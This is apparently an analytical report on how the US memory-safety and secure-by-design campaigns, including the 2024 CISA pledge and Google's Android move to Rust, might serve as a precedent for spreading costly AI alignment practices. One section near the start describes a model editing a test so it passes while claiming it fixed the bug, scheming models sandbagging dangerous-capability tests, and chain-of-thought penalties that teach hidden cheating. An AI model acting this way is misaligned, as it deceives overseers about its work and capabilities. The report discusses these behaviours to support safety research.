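# Memory-safety and secure-by-design campaigns as a precedent for spreading costly AI alignment practices

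## What is being compared, and why?

Between November 2022 and June 2025, the United States government and several of its allies tried to persuade software companies to change how they write software. They mainly asked companies to stop writing new code in programming languages that permit memory-safety bugs, a very old and very common kind of security flaw, and to publish plans for removing these bugs from their existing code. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which coordinates the defence of American infrastructure against hackers, led the effort, nearly all of which was voluntary.

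AI developers now face a similar request from some safety researchers, who want them to adopt training practices that would make AI models less likely to deceive the people who run them. Some of those practices may make a model slower, more expensive or less capable. The software campaign is a useful precedent because it is recent, asked a whole industry for expensive changes that customers could hardly see, and has run long enough to leave a record.

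### Memory-safety bugs and the languages that block them

A running program keeps its data in memory, a long row of numbered cells that each hold one byte, enough for one letter of English. Suppose a programmer sets aside 8 cells for a user's name, and the next 4 cells happen to hold that user's access level, where zero means an ordinary user and any other number means an administrator. In C, a language from the 1970s that still underlies most operating systems, the simplest ways of copying text do not check whether the text fits. If someone types a 12-character name, the first 8 characters fill the space for the name and the other 4 overwrite the access level. The access level is no longer zero, so the program treats that person as an administrator.

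Programmers call this a buffer overflow. Programs also store in memory the address of the instruction to run next, and an attacker who uses an overflow to overwrite that address can make the program run code of their choosing. CISA and the FBI's *Secure by Design Alert* on buffer overflows calls them "unforgivable" defects because effective ways of preventing them have existed for a long time.

Reading can go wrong in the same way as writing. CISA's *The Case for Memory Safe Roadmaps* (2023) gives the example of a program that tries to read item 11 from a list of 10 and gets something from a different list, which might be a password. A program can also keep using a memory address after it has handed that memory back to the system and the system has reused it for something else. This is a "use after free" bug.

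A memory-safe language does the checking for the programmer, partly while the program runs. The program stores each buffer's length and compares each position with that length before it reads or writes. In the example above, the attempt to write a ninth byte into an 8-byte space fails with an error. The program may crash, but the stranger does not become an administrator. Java and Go work like this, and they prevent use-after-free bugs with a garbage collector, which frees a piece of memory only once nothing in the program can still reach it.

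The remaining checks happen before the program runs. A compiler, the tool that translates source code into machine instructions, can reject code that breaks the language's rules. Rust, a newer language, depends heavily on this. Each piece of data in Rust has a single owner, and the compiler works out how long every reference to that data lasts. It will not compile a program in which a reference outlives the data it points to. Rust still checks lengths at run time when the compiler cannot check them in advance. The US National Security Agency (NSA), quoted in ITPro's *US lawmakers are pushing for a shift to memory safe programming languages*, describes the protection as a combination of compile-time and run-time checks.

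Memory-safe languages have drawbacks. A garbage collector uses processor time and memory and can introduce delays at unpredictable moments. CISA and its partner agencies consider the effect negligible on modern hardware but accept that it can matter in small embedded devices. Rust has no garbage collector, but its rules take time to learn. The safety guarantee is also incomplete. Rust programmers can mark code "unsafe" to switch off some of the checks, and almost any program in a memory-safe language will call older C or C++ libraries, which the guarantee does not cover.

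For a long time, performance was the best excuse for staying with C. In *The Urgent Need for Memory Safety in Software Products*, a post from his time as a senior technical adviser at CISA, Lord argues that until a few years ago the industry had no language that combined the speed of C and C++ with built-in memory safety. Rust reached version 1.0 in 2015. Before then, engineers relied on partial defences such as training programmers, testing programs with random input, and randomising the layout of memory so that attackers could not predict it. Lord calls these defences clever but ultimately insufficient.

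Governments picked this flaw over others because of the scale of the problem. The roadmap guide reports that memory-safety bugs made up about 70 percent of the CVEs (publicly catalogued vulnerabilities) in Microsoft's products between 2006 and 2018, and about the same share of vulnerabilities in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Both figures come from companies with very large amounts of C and C++ code, so a firm that builds web applications in Java would see a very different share. They also count bugs and are a poor measure of damage. The figure closest to real harm comes from Google's Project Zero, which studies flaws that attackers exploited before the software's maker knew of them. Of the 58 such cases it analysed for 2021, 39 (67 percent) were memory bugs. The White House (2024) traced a run of famous attacks to the same cause, from the Morris worm of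 1988 to the Blastpass exploit of 2023.

### Secure by design, and the campaign for it

"Secure by design" is the principle that software makers should remove known security flaws before shipping a product. Companies have traditionally shipped first, waited for someone to find the flaws and then issued patches, which customers install at their own expense. Ten agencies from seven countries set out the principle in CISA's *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023). They asked manufacturers to treat customers' security as a core business goal, to be open about vulnerabilities, and to put senior executives in charge of the change. A companion idea, "secure by default", means that protective settings come switched on and cost nothing extra, which the agencies compared to seat belts in a new car.

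The agencies wrote that products built this way would still have vulnerabilities. But they bet that a large share of vulnerabilities come from a few root causes, so one decision early in development can remove a whole class of them. Memory safety is the clearest example, since the decision is which programming language to use. That decision is also among the most expensive, at least for a company with decades of C code.

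The main documents came out over about two and a half years.

- **November 2022.** The NSA (2022) published guidance recommending memory-safe languages "when possible", with other defences to harden the code that remained.
- **April 2023.** CISA and its partners issued the first secure-by-design paper. CISA dates the start of its initiative to this month.
- **December 2023.** CISA, the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and New Zealand published the roadmap guide. It asked each manufacturer for a memory-safety roadmap, meaning a public plan with dates for removing memory-safety bugs from its products.
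- **February 2024.** The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director released a technical report, *Back to the Building Blocks*, which made the case for memory-safe languages and called for better ways to measure the security of software.
- **May 2024.** CISA announced that 68 companies, Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services among them, had signed its voluntary Secure by Design Pledge, with seven goals to pursue within a year of signing.
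- **October 2024.** In CISA and FBI's *Product Security Bad Practices* (2024), the agencies listed habits they considered exceptionally risky in software for critical infrastructure. The list included having no published memory-safety roadmap by 1 January 2026 for existing products in memory-unsafe languages.
- **June 2025.** The NSA (2025) and CISA released a joint guide to adopting memory-safe languages, which told organisations that they need not rewrite all their existing code.

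The tone of these documents changed more than their substance. In October 2024, a "bad practices" list from CISA and the FBI called it "dangerous" to start a new product line for critical infrastructure in C or C++ where a memory-safe alternative was readily available. Eight months later, under a new administration, the NSA and CISA urged organisations to consider whether the switch was practical for them. But the 2023 roadmap guide had already said that the transition would need significant investment and years of planning, and even the "bad practices" list imposed no requirements. Later sections cover how companies responded to the pledge and the request for roadmaps, and what the government later withdrew.

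### Scheming and alignment training practices

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind today's chatbots and coding assistants, first learns to predict text. Its developer then trains it further, typically by having it attempt many tasks, scoring the attempts by hand or with software, and using an algorithm to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This can change the model's behaviour a great deal, but the scores reflect only what the scorer can see.

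Suppose a model is asked to make a failing test pass. It could fix the bug, or it could edit the test and report that it fixed the bug. If the scorer checks only whether the test passes, both attempts earn the same score, and training reinforces whichever one the model made.

Researchers reserve the word "scheming" for a more serious possibility, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend while appearing to comply. For instance, a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities because a good result would lead its developer to restrict it. "Goal" here can mean just a steady tendency to steer towards some outcome, whether or not the model wants things the way a person does. Scheming differs from ordinary error because it is concealed. Testers can notice and correct a model that fails openly, but a scheming model would look much like a well-behaved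 one in testing.

An alignment training practice is a choice a developer makes in training a model, meant to make the model pursue the intended goals and not deceive anyone about them.

The first is restraint about the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before its answer. Developers can read this text, or have another model read it, for signs of misbehaviour. A model that is about to edit the test may well write that it is going to. If developers penalise such sentences during training, the model can avoid the penalty either by no longer cheating or by cheating without writing about it. The training pushes towards both, and developers may not be able to tell which one they got. Some researchers therefore recommend neither rewarding nor penalising the chain of thought, so that it continues to show what the model is doing.

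A developer that leaves a model's chain of thought unsupervised may give up performance, money or time. Unsupervised reasoning can be long, which makes it expensive to run. It can also be hard to read, or contain things a company would not want a customer to see, so the company has to hide or summarise it. The developer also gives up scoring the intermediate steps of a solution, which is a direct way to improve the model's reasoning and its final answers.

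The other example is training a model explicitly against covert behaviour. The developer builds situations in which the model could get a better result by hiding something, such as a broken rule or deliberate underperformance, and rewards it for acting openly or reporting the conflict to a person. The developer may also give the model written rules against covert action and train it to reason through them before it acts. Building these situations takes staff time and computing power that could have gone into improving the model's performance. The resulting model might also ask permission more often, or decline tasks that a rival's model would finish. A weakness closely related to the one above is that training may teach the model to hide covert acts better if it punishes only the ones that somebody catches.

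Either practice could turn out to be cheap, and a model that reports honestly on its own work could be worth more to a buyer.

### The incentives the two cases share

This report compares the two requests because they share four features. The developer pays for the practice, but other people bear most of the harm when it is missing. Buyers cannot easily see whether a product has it, and a firm that adopts it alone may lose ground to rivals that do not. The following sections test the comparison.

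For software, the agencies' own documents support the first three features fairly directly. The agencies admitted in the 2023 paper that taking responsibility for customers' security may raise development costs. They pointed out that customers pay for patching, and that cyber breaches have led hospitals to cancel surgery, which harms patients who never chose the software. On visibility, they urged manufacturers to make investments that would be "invisible" to customers, such as changing programming languages. The White House's *ONCD Rallies Industry, Academia, and Civil Society to Join Effort* (2024), a fact sheet for the technical report, described measuring software security as one of the hardest open research problems, one that experts have struggled with for decades. Customers would therefore have trouble judging security even if they looked, because experts have no good way to measure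 it.

The evidence for the fourth feature is thinner. The agencies asked manufacturers to put security ahead of features and speed to market, which makes sense only if companies have incentives to do the opposite. This suggests competitive pressure, but it does not show that any particular firm lost customers by moving first.

A little algebra shows how the pieces fit. Let *c* be what the practice costs the firm, and *b* what it saves the firm itself, for example in emergency patches it no longer has to write. Let *p* be the extra money customers will pay for a safer product, and *s* the profit the firm loses to rivals that skip the practice. A firm looking only at its own accounts adopts the practice when

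*b* + *p* > *c* + *s*.

Now let *e* be the losses that everyone else avoids. For society as a whole, the practice is worth having when *b* + *e* > *c*, because *p* and *s* are mostly transfers of money. But the firm's calculation leaves out *e*. If buyers cannot see the difference, *p* is close to zero, and if no rival follows, *s* is at its largest. Much of the campaign can be understood as an attempt to change one of these quantities. Purchasing rules and public criticism are meant to raise *p*. A pledge that many companies sign together is meant to reduce *s*. A law adds a penalty for doing nothing.

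The strength of the precedent depends a good deal on the size of *b*. CISA and its partners maintained that secure design lowers maintenance and patching costs in the long run, and CISA and FBI cite Google's Android team as having switched languages because prevention would cost less than continued repair. If that holds for most companies, then *b* is bigger than *c*, and the campaign was asking firms to do something already in their interest that they had been slow to notice or reluctant to pay for up front, which is much easier to ask for than a lasting sacrifice. The software campaign would then be a weaker precedent for any alignment practice whose cost the developer never recovers.

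## What did the 2024 pledge ask, and did its signers do it?

CISA launched the Secure by Design Pledge on 8 May 2024 at the RSA Conference, a big annual security industry gathering. The pledge should be the easiest part of the campaign to check, because it had a list of signers, a one-year deadline and a request to report publicly. It covered enterprise software, the programs and online services that companies and governments buy. Consumer products and physical devices were out of scope, though signers could report on those too.

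### The seven goals

The text is on the web page of CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge*. Signers promised to work towards seven goals over the following year:

1. Get more customers to use multi-factor authentication (MFA), which means proving who you are with something besides a password, such as a code from a phone or a small hardware key.
2. Reduce default passwords, the ones that are the same on every copy of a product until the customer changes them.
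3. Significantly reduce at least one class of vulnerability.
4. Get customers to install more security patches, for instance by making updates automatic.
5. Publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which lets members of the public test the products, gives them a way to report flaws and commits the company not to take legal action over good-faith testing.
6. Fill in two standard fields in every CVE record, one for the kind of programming mistake behind the flaw and one for the affected product, and publish CVEs promptly for serious flaws that customers have to patch or that attackers are already using.
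7. Give customers better evidence of break-ins, for instance by including activity logs in the basic version of a product.

An outsider can check the goals on disclosure policies and CVE records without the company's help, because both are public. The other five goals call for "measurable" change. Showing this would normally require figures from before and after, but CISA was willing to accept much less. For MFA, a company could publish adoption figures over time, broken down by type of user and login, which would be strong evidence. But it could also write a blog post about having switched MFA on by default, or join discussions about login standards and explain how these would eventually lead to progress.

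Signers also chose which products to cover and how to measure them. They could start with a few products and publish a plan for the rest. They promised to make "a good-faith effort to work towards" the goals. CISA expected a company that made measurable progress to document it publicly within a year, and encouraged a company that made none to tell the agency what it had tried. The pledge had no legal force, and CISA did not check whether anyone kept it. It is hard to say what would count as breaking such a promise. A company that signed and then reported nothing would look bad, but nobody could show that it hadn't tried.

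Some of CISA's suggestions would have cost companies revenue. One was to include single sign-on, which lets employees use one company login for many programs, in the basic version of a product. Some vendors charge extra for it, and Resilient Cyber's commentary on the pledge, *A Digital Scouts Honor*, points to a website devoted to criticising the practice. Because this was only a suggestion, a signer could work on the MFA goal while still charging extra for single sign-on.

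### Where memory safety fits

Memory safety was one of several examples CISA gave for the goal on classes of vulnerability, and each signer could pick one class and ignore the rest. The other examples included SQL injection, in which a program pastes a user's input into a database command, so the user can insert commands of their own. They also included cross-site scripting, in which a web page displays a stranger's text without making it safe, so the stranger's code runs in other visitors' browsers.

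These choices require very different amounts of work. A company can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, usually without changing programming languages. Removing memory-safety bugs often means rewriting large amounts of C and C++, which can take years, as Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) points out. A company with both problems could choose the easier one and still satisfy the pledge in full. Even a company that chose memory safety did not have to remove any bugs within the year, because CISA counted publishing a memory-safety roadmap as a way to demonstrate measurable progress.

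Two competitors could both sign the 2024 pledge and take on very different costs. This weakens the main economic argument for a joint pledge, which is that a company loses less to its rivals if they all take on the same cost at the same time.

CISA also warned that a company doing well on this goal might report more CVEs for a while. That makes sense, because a company that looks harder for flaws will find more of them. An outsider therefore can't learn much from a signer's CVE count during the pledge's one year. A rise could come from diligence or from bad code, and a fall could mean that the company had stopped looking.

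### Who signed

The number of signers grew quickly at first. CISA announced 68 at the launch, and Government Technology's *More Software Companies Sign Federal Secure by Design Pledge* put the number at nearly 160 that summer. Cobb (2024), in *CISA’s Secure By Design*, counted 199 in September. There were 248 by the half-way mark in November, according to The Record's *CISA’s Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress*, an interview with one of the officials who ran the project. Nextgov/FCW's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* gives about 300 for April 2025. Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026), a page by a firm that sells security assessments, gives 367 for June 2026.

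The pledge gained 180 signers in its first six months, about 50 in the next five, and fewer than 70 in the fourteen months after that. One likely explanation is that the companies with the least to change signed first.

Many signers are security companies, for which a public promise about security is also advertising. CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge Signers*, when it had 267 names, included CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Tenable, Zscaler and many smaller security firms. The list extended beyond security firms to Cisco, IBM, Salesforce, T-Mobile and Focus School Software. Jon Clay, a vice president at the security firm Trend Micro, said in The Record's *These major software firms took CISA’s secure-by-design pledge* that the signers were "a very small fraction of developers in the world".

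### How many reported anything

Jack Cable, the CISA adviser in the half-way interview, said in late October 2024 that there had been "maybe 15 or so" concrete reports. He was pleased with their detail and thought the pledge had exceeded expectations. Fifteen reports from 248 companies is about 6 percent, but no signer had reached its deadline yet, so we can conclude little from the low number.

CISA also set up a page, *Secure by Design Progress Reports*, with links to what signers had published. Around the middle of 2025, about when the original 68 signers reached their deadline, it listed nine companies, or about 3 percent of all signers: Amazon Web Services (AWS), Automox, Chainguard, Cloudflare, Fortinet, Fortra, Ivanti, Snowflake and Versasec.

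The true share was higher. Microsoft had published a long report by then but was not on the page. Tenable and Trend Micro were also missing, although Bugcrowd, which runs disclosure programmes for other firms, praised both for detailed public updates. Nobody seems to have published a full count.

Some of the entries are thin. Ivanti lists its disclosure policy and the news that the CVE programme had authorised it to assign its own CVE numbers. Snowflake's three entries are all about passwords and MFA. Cloudflare's only entry is a post on reducing classes of vulnerability, the goal that includes memory safety. CISA added a disclaimer that it does not enforce or verify the pledge, and that listing a company does not mean CISA attests to the security of its products. The page therefore shows only that a company published something.

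Cable thought this would put pressure on companies because customers could see from a missing report which signers had done nothing, so CISA would not remove anyone from the list of signers. But the signers and the reports were on separate pages. A customer would have to compare them name by name, and would then wrongly conclude that Microsoft had reported nothing. This weakens the pressure, because it also falls on companies that did the work.

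### What the reports contain

Signers reported more figures for the MFA goal than for any other, so it best shows how they used their freedom to choose a metric. The figures below come from the companies' own reports, except those for AWS and Okta, which their executives gave to The Record halfway through the pledge period.

| Company | What it reported on MFA | What a reader would need to judge progress |
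|---|---|---|
| AWS | Nearly 700,000 customers enrolled for the first time since April 2024 | The total number of customers |
| Fortinet | 95 percent of customers use it on their cloud accounts | The share before signing |
| Google | Over 70 percent of accounts in regular use benefit from automatic enrolment | The share before signing |
| Microsoft (GitHub) | Almost 50 percent of contributing users have it | The share a year earlier |
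| Okta | 91 percent of administrators use it | The share before signing |

Most of these figures probably reflect real security gains, but only AWS's figure shows an increase since signing. That figure could represent a large or a small fraction of its customers. The companies also count different people, so a buyer can't use the figures to compare the companies.

Google gave the most impressive account of reducing classes of vulnerability. In 2013 it began changing the tools its engineers use to query its main databases. The old tools accepted a command as ordinary text. The new ones accept only a special data type, which engineers can build only in approved ways that keep untrusted text out of the command. Code that pastes in raw text does not compile, much as Rust code that misuses memory does not. Google says it has seen no SQL injection bug in hundreds of applications built on those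 databases over the past decade. It also reported 90 percent fewer cross-site scripting bugs in its core products over ten years.

Google's reported record on memory safety is just as good. Memory-safety bugs fell from 76 percent to 24 percent of the vulnerabilities in Android between 2019 and 2024. Google also described a change to Chrome that mitigated 57 percent of use-after-free bugs in the browser's most privileged processes. But in this part of its account, Google did not say how much of its code is still in C++, only that memory-safe languages make up "a large portion" of the total.

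All of these periods begin years before the pledge. Google acknowledged this, writing that its October 2024 paper focused on what it had "already accomplished over the past two decades". The paper has a lot of information about Google but almost none about what changed in the five months after it signed.

Microsoft's report on its first year under the pledge covered 18 months, going back to November 2023, when it announced its company-wide security programme, the Secure Future Initiative. Microsoft claimed "measurable increases in the installation of security patches" but did not say how large they were. Its closest figure was a claimed 60 percent cut in the time to adopt updates, from a feature that installs them without restarting the computer. It gave no starting figure and did not say how many customers use the feature. On memory safety, Microsoft said it was committed to using Rust for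 new products and moving existing ones to it. It named a few areas where this work had begun, including the software that runs inside its Surface computers, but gave no dates and did not say what share of its code was involved.

Fortinet makes firewalls and other equipment for the edge of a company's network. In *CISA’s ‘Secure by Design’ Pledge*, its security chief, Windsor (2025), went through the pledge's goals one by one in November 2025, a year and a half after the company signed. On patching, he wrote that automatic updates had reached more than a million devices. On classes of vulnerability, he wrote that Fortinet had "begun removing" SQL injection and buffer overflow flaws and would continue in future releases. Buffer overflows are memory-safety bugs, so this is one of the few places where a signer tied the pledge directly to the campaign's main concern. The pledge asked for a significant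 and measurable reduction within twelve months, but Windsor did not say how many such flaws there were, how many were left or when the work would end.

Sophos, another security company, offers an example of a more checkable report. At the half-way mark its security chief, Ross McKerchar, told The Record that new logging features would arrive by the following July and that customers would be able to schedule automatic firewall updates by the following September. These promises are small, but customers could check whether Sophos had kept them by those dates. Sophos has also continued to report on its progress. It admitted in July 2025 that it had not fully met every goal, according to Bright Defense, and McKerchar (2026), in *Secure by Design in practice*, announced that the company would replace its single yearly update with separate, more detailed ones for each product.

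### Did the pledge cause any of it?

Much of what the large signers reported was in place or planned before May 2024. Sophos already required MFA for all users. AWS's security chief said the company was "well aligned" with the pledge on the day it signed. Fortinet had already removed default passwords, published a disclosure policy and recorded the type of mistake in its CVE records. It called disclosure policies "already an integral part" of its work in a press release reproduced in Zawya's *Fortinet reaffirms its commitment to secure product development processes*. Microsoft had promised in October 2023 to give customers more log data.

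CISA had asked signers that already met a goal to describe publicly how they did it, so the companies did nothing wrong by reporting this. Good descriptions may also help other companies adopt the same practices. But a reader who credits the pledge with everything in the reports will greatly overestimate its effect.

Some changes followed the pledge's launch. Microsoft began publishing CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services in June 2024, which went further than the pledge required, and made MFA compulsory for administrators of several cloud products that October. AWS started requiring MFA for administrator accounts in July. Fortinet switched on automatic updates for its entry-level devices. Google said it would make MFA compulsory for Google Cloud customers during 2025. The timing alone doesn't show that the pledge caused these changes. A company the size of AWS probably does not design,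 test and ship a compulsory login step in two months, so that work was likely under way before the launch.

The best evidence of an effect comes from Okta, which sells login systems. Its security chief, David Bradbury, said that the company had found gaps in some of its own default settings "in the process of making this commitment" and intended to close them. A pledge could plausibly work this way, because someone has to review the products before the company can sign, and the review turns up problems. But this is one statement by an executive with an interest in sounding responsible, and the gaps he described were in default settings, which are fairly easy to change.

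Cable said that the pledge let companies make small improvements faster than they otherwise would, which is a narrower claim than saying it created new work. He could well be right, but testing this would require the companies' schedules from before they signed, and none of the signers discussed above published one.

Another test would compare signers with similar companies that didn't sign. There appears to be no published study of this kind, though part of it would be fairly easy to do. Oracle, SAP, Adobe and Atlassian all sell enterprise software on a large scale, and none of them was on the 267-name list. A researcher could use public CVE records to check whether signers such as Salesforce and IBM became more likely than these four to fill in the required fields after May 2024. A similar comparison could work for disclosure policies. Companies that were already improving may have been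 more likely to sign, so the researcher would also need to compare trends from before the pledge. These comparisons wouldn't measure progress on memory safety.

### Verdicts on the pledge

Cable told The Record that CISA wanted a civil-society organisation to review progress, because the agency did not want to be "both the convener and the arbiter". CISA also meant to publish its own figures on CVE records and disclosure policies, the two goals it could measure from outside. Neither the review nor the figures seem to have appeared. Two of the officials who led the initiative, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, resigned in April 2025, a few weeks before the first deadline.

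The remaining evidence is opinion. About six months into the pledge, Bugcrowd argued that many signers had shared nothing, creating "a troubling accountability gap", and that the pledge could become a box-ticking exercise. It wanted CISA to publish a yearly report and suggested that purchasing rules or regulation might have to follow. Bugcrowd has a commercial interest in stricter enforcement because it sells disclosure programmes, which companies need for one of the goals, but its complaint about missing reports fits the counts above. In ISMS.online's *Why vendors may struggle to maintain secure by design momentum*, independent experts thought the project worthy but were unsure that it would do much.

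By September 2026, Help Net Security was treating it as settled that the voluntary pledges had "underdelivered", citing the same few types of flaw that keep recurring in CISA's data on attacks. That data covers the whole industry, including companies that never signed and software released long before 2024, so it can't show that the signers in particular fell short.

The pledge's defenders can reasonably answer most of this by saying that a harder pledge would have had far fewer signers. Cable said that CISA needed goals that were ambitious but that companies "felt comfortable committing to". Windsor, from Fortinet, said they were realistic for small firms but still left large ones something to improve, and BlackBerry's head of public policy, Marjorie Dickman, made a similar point. The pledge could have been a real change for a small company that had never published a disclosure policy or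 reported on its security. Around 150 people also attended each of CISA's monthly calls, where signers described their work to one another in confidence. Companies may have adopted ideas from those calls without saying so publicly.

It is plausible that the pledge led some signers to meet the goals that took little work, and a proper assessment would be most likely to find an effect there. But nobody has published the figure that would support this, the number of signers that had no disclosure policy or public report before they joined and had one a year later. The companies with the best-known reports are mostly large ones that had been writing about their security for years.

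A low bar would also be easier to defend if CISA had raised it later. In late 2024, officials intended to expand the pledge in its second year and require signers to drop some of the habits on the government's "bad practices" list, which included starting new products in C or C++. Okta's Bradbury said his company would not oppose a longer list of goals. The pledge still had its original seven goals when Bright Defense described it in June 2026.

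## What did memory safety cost at Google's Android, and why did it pay?

Google has published far more about moving Android to memory-safe languages than any other pledge signer discussed so far has about a similar move. CISA and the FBI used Android as their example of prevention costing less than repair. Much of the campaign's economic case therefore depends on whether that example is accurate. Google began the move around 2019, before the campaign, so the campaign did not cause it.

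Most of the parts of Android that apps use directly are written in Java. The lower layers, such as Bluetooth and media decoding, need direct access to hardware and predictable timing, which a garbage collector makes difficult. Google had written those layers in C and C++, and memory bugs consistently made up about 70 percent of Android's high-severity vulnerabilities.

Google's *Rust in the Android platform* (2021) announced that engineers could now write the operating system itself in Rust. It explained that Android already had tens of millions of lines of C and C++, too many to rewrite even if every engineer on the team worked on nothing else. Google would instead keep the old code, fix its bugs as people found them, and steer new work towards Rust.

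### Why the old code could stay

Google's argument for leaving that much risky code in place starts from the age of the bugs. The team checked when programmers had introduced each memory bug and found that about half were less than a year old. Testers, outside researchers and attackers have been finding the bugs in old code for years, and engineers have fixed them along the way, while code from last month has had none of that attention.

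Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) states the argument mathematically. If people find and fix roughly the same fraction of the remaining bugs each year, the number left from any one batch shrinks exponentially, with a fixed half-life. A company can then reduce the total just by adding fewer new bugs while it keeps fixing old ones at the same rate.

In an example with invented numbers, programmers add 100 hidden memory bugs to a code base every year, and people find and fix half of any batch within 2.5 years. That half-life corresponds to a yearly removal rate of ln 2 ÷ 2.5, or about 0.277 of the existing bugs. The total levels off when removals match additions, at 100 ÷ 0.277, or about 361 bugs.

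Now suppose the company switches languages for most of its new code, which cuts the inflow by 80 percent, to 20 bugs a year. It changes the old code only to fix bugs. The stock then falls from 361 toward 20 ÷ 0.277, or about 72. The gap halves every 2.5 years, so after five years a quarter of it remains and the stock is about 144.

| Years after the switch | Hidden bugs in the code | Bugs found per year |
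|---|---|---|
| 0 | 361 | 100 |
| 2.5 | 216 | 60 |
| 5 | 144 | 40 |
| 10 | 90 | 25 |
| Long run | 72 | 20 |

The alternatives do worse. If the company kept writing C++ but found bugs twice as fast, the stock of bugs would settle at about 180, and the company would pay for the extra searching every year. Rewriting the oldest code would also be a poor use of money. If the company had added the same amount of code every year for 20 years, code more than five years old would make up three quarters of the total but contain only about a quarter of the bugs.

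Google ran a simulation along these lines with numbers similar to its own. In the simulation, the code base doubled every six years, the switch to memory-safe languages for new code took ten years, and bugs lasted 2.5 years on average, a half-life of about 1.7 years. Memory-safety bugs fell steeply by the end, even though the total amount of unsafe code was still growing.

It is clearer that vulnerabilities decline as code ages than how fast they decline. Google estimates that five-year-old code has 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code if vulnerabilities last as long as they have in Android and Chromium. The figure is 3.4 times with lifetimes from a 2022 study of open-source software by Alexopoulos and colleagues, which implies an average lifetime of about four years.

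Both estimates have a potentially serious weakness because researchers can only measure the lifetimes of bugs that somebody has found. If old code contains many bugs that nobody has looked hard enough to find, the true average lifetime is longer and old code is more dangerous than it seems.

There are early signs that AI tools are now finding such bugs. *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026), a press item reposted on a FreeBSD forum, reports that the number of CVEs fixed in each Linux kernel release rose from around 500 to more than 1,500 in a few releases. It links the rise to generative AI and notes that many of the bugs are minor and in old or obscure drivers. This evidence is thin, but a sudden rise in the rate of discovery would make it riskier to leave old code alone. In the invented example, doubling that rate five years after the switch would raise the bugs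 found from 40 a year to 80, even if nobody made any new mistakes. The company would be safer in the end if its own people found them first.

### What happened to the bug count

Google's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022) counted the memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android's security bulletin, which lists critical and high-severity flaws reported by Google's staff and by outside researchers in its reward programme. The number fell from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022. It rose slightly in 2023, which Google attributed to an unusually large number of reports that year. Google projected 36 for 2024, based on 27 reported by the September bulletin. Vander Stoep's *Rust in Android* (November 2025) reported that memory-safety bugs had fallen below 20 percent of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time. The count also fell, by about 84 percent from 2019 to the 2024 projection, so the smaller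 share does not only reflect growth in other kinds of bug.

Memory-safety bugs were also the ones most worth preventing. In 2022, they made up 36 percent of the vulnerabilities in the bulletin, but 86 percent of those with the highest severity rating and 89 percent of those an attacker could exploit remotely.

It is much less clear that Rust caused the fall. About three quarters of it had happened by 2022, when Rust was still new to Android. In Android 13, that year's release, Rust made up about 21 percent of new code in the low-level languages (C, C++ and Rust). Android 13 was also the first release in which most new code of all kinds was memory-safe, so Java and Kotlin, which Android engineers already knew, must account for much of the shift to memory-safe languages up to that point.

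Google's own decay argument can be used to check how much of the decline even that wider shift can explain. If Google had stopped adding memory bugs altogether in 2019, the yearly count would have fallen from 223 to about 67 by 2022 with an average bug lifetime of 2.5 years, or to about 107 with a four-year lifetime. The actual count was 85, even though Google was still writing a great deal of C++, so it fell faster than a change of language could easily have achieved alone.

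Part of the rest probably came from better defences for the C and C++ code. Over the same years, Google expanded its automated testing with random inputs and introduced Scudo, a memory allocator (the component that gives programs memory) designed to make memory bugs harder to exploit. Google acknowledged that these tools helped, and said in 2024 that they might be why its results were better than its simulation. It also argued that they could not be the main cause, since other projects had adopted the same tools without a major change in their mix of vulnerabilities. The argument is reasonable, but Google did not name the projects, and they may have differed from Android in other ways.

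The counts also depend on Google's judgement about what is a vulnerability and how severe it is. In *justafewbugs*, the security researcher Li-Yates (2026) claims to have found eight flaws that Google fixed in shipped code after closing the reports as duplicates or as not vulnerabilities. Nobody appears to have verified this, and the researcher is in a dispute with Google over payment. A duplicate may already be counted under somebody else's report. Even if Google leaves out some real flaws, this would distort the trend only if Google had become stricter since 2019 about what to count.

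Google's figures cover the Android platform, not everything in a phone, and seem to leave out code from chip makers. In March 2026 Google warned that attackers appeared to be exploiting a memory-corruption bug in Qualcomm chips. Computer Weekly's *Zero-day in Android phone chips under active attack* (2026) put the number of affected chipset models at well over 200.

### How much safer is the Rust code?

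Vander Stoep claims that Android's Rust code has more than 1,000 times fewer memory-safety vulnerabilities per line than its C and C++ code. The Rust rate is based on a single potential vulnerability, which Google found in about 5 million lines of Rust in the Android platform, or 0.2 per million lines. The historical rate for C and C++ was close to 1,000 per million lines. That is about 5,000 times the Rust rate, so "more than 1,000" leaves some room for error.

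The bug, CVE-2025-48530, was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, a library that decodes images, in code that a programmer had marked "unsafe". The Hacker News (2025) gives its severity as 8.1 out of 10. Google caught it before any public release and patched it in August 2025. Scudo would have blocked an attack anyway, because it surrounds large blocks of memory with guard pages, which no program may touch. A program that runs past the end of its buffer hits one and crashes.

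A rate estimated from one event is very uncertain. Statisticians usually model rare, independent events like this with a Poisson distribution. Under that model, one observed event gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.025 to 5.6 for the true average. Over 5 million lines, that is about 0.005 to 1.1 vulnerabilities per million lines. If the C and C++ figure is right, Rust's rate could therefore be anywhere from about 900 to about 200,000 times lower.

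There is more reason to doubt the number for C and C++. It matches a figure that Google gave in 2022 for "many" C and C++ components, with media, Bluetooth and NFC (the short-range radio used for contactless payments) as examples. Attackers and researchers have concentrated on components like these for years because they process data from strangers. New C++ written by the same engineers with modern testing tools, in a typical part of Android, would presumably have fewer vulnerabilities per line.

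The Rust code is also young. Android had about 1.5 million lines of it in late 2022 and about 5 million three years later, so the average line was around two years old. If bugs last between 2.5 and 4 years on average, people would have found only about 40 to 55 percent of its vulnerabilities by then. The table adds these corrections one at a time. The tenfold reduction in the last row is a guess, deliberately unfavorable to Rust.

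| Assumption | Rust vulnerabilities per million lines | C and C++ vulnerabilities per million lines | Rust's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's figures as given | 0.2 | 1,000 | 5,000 times |
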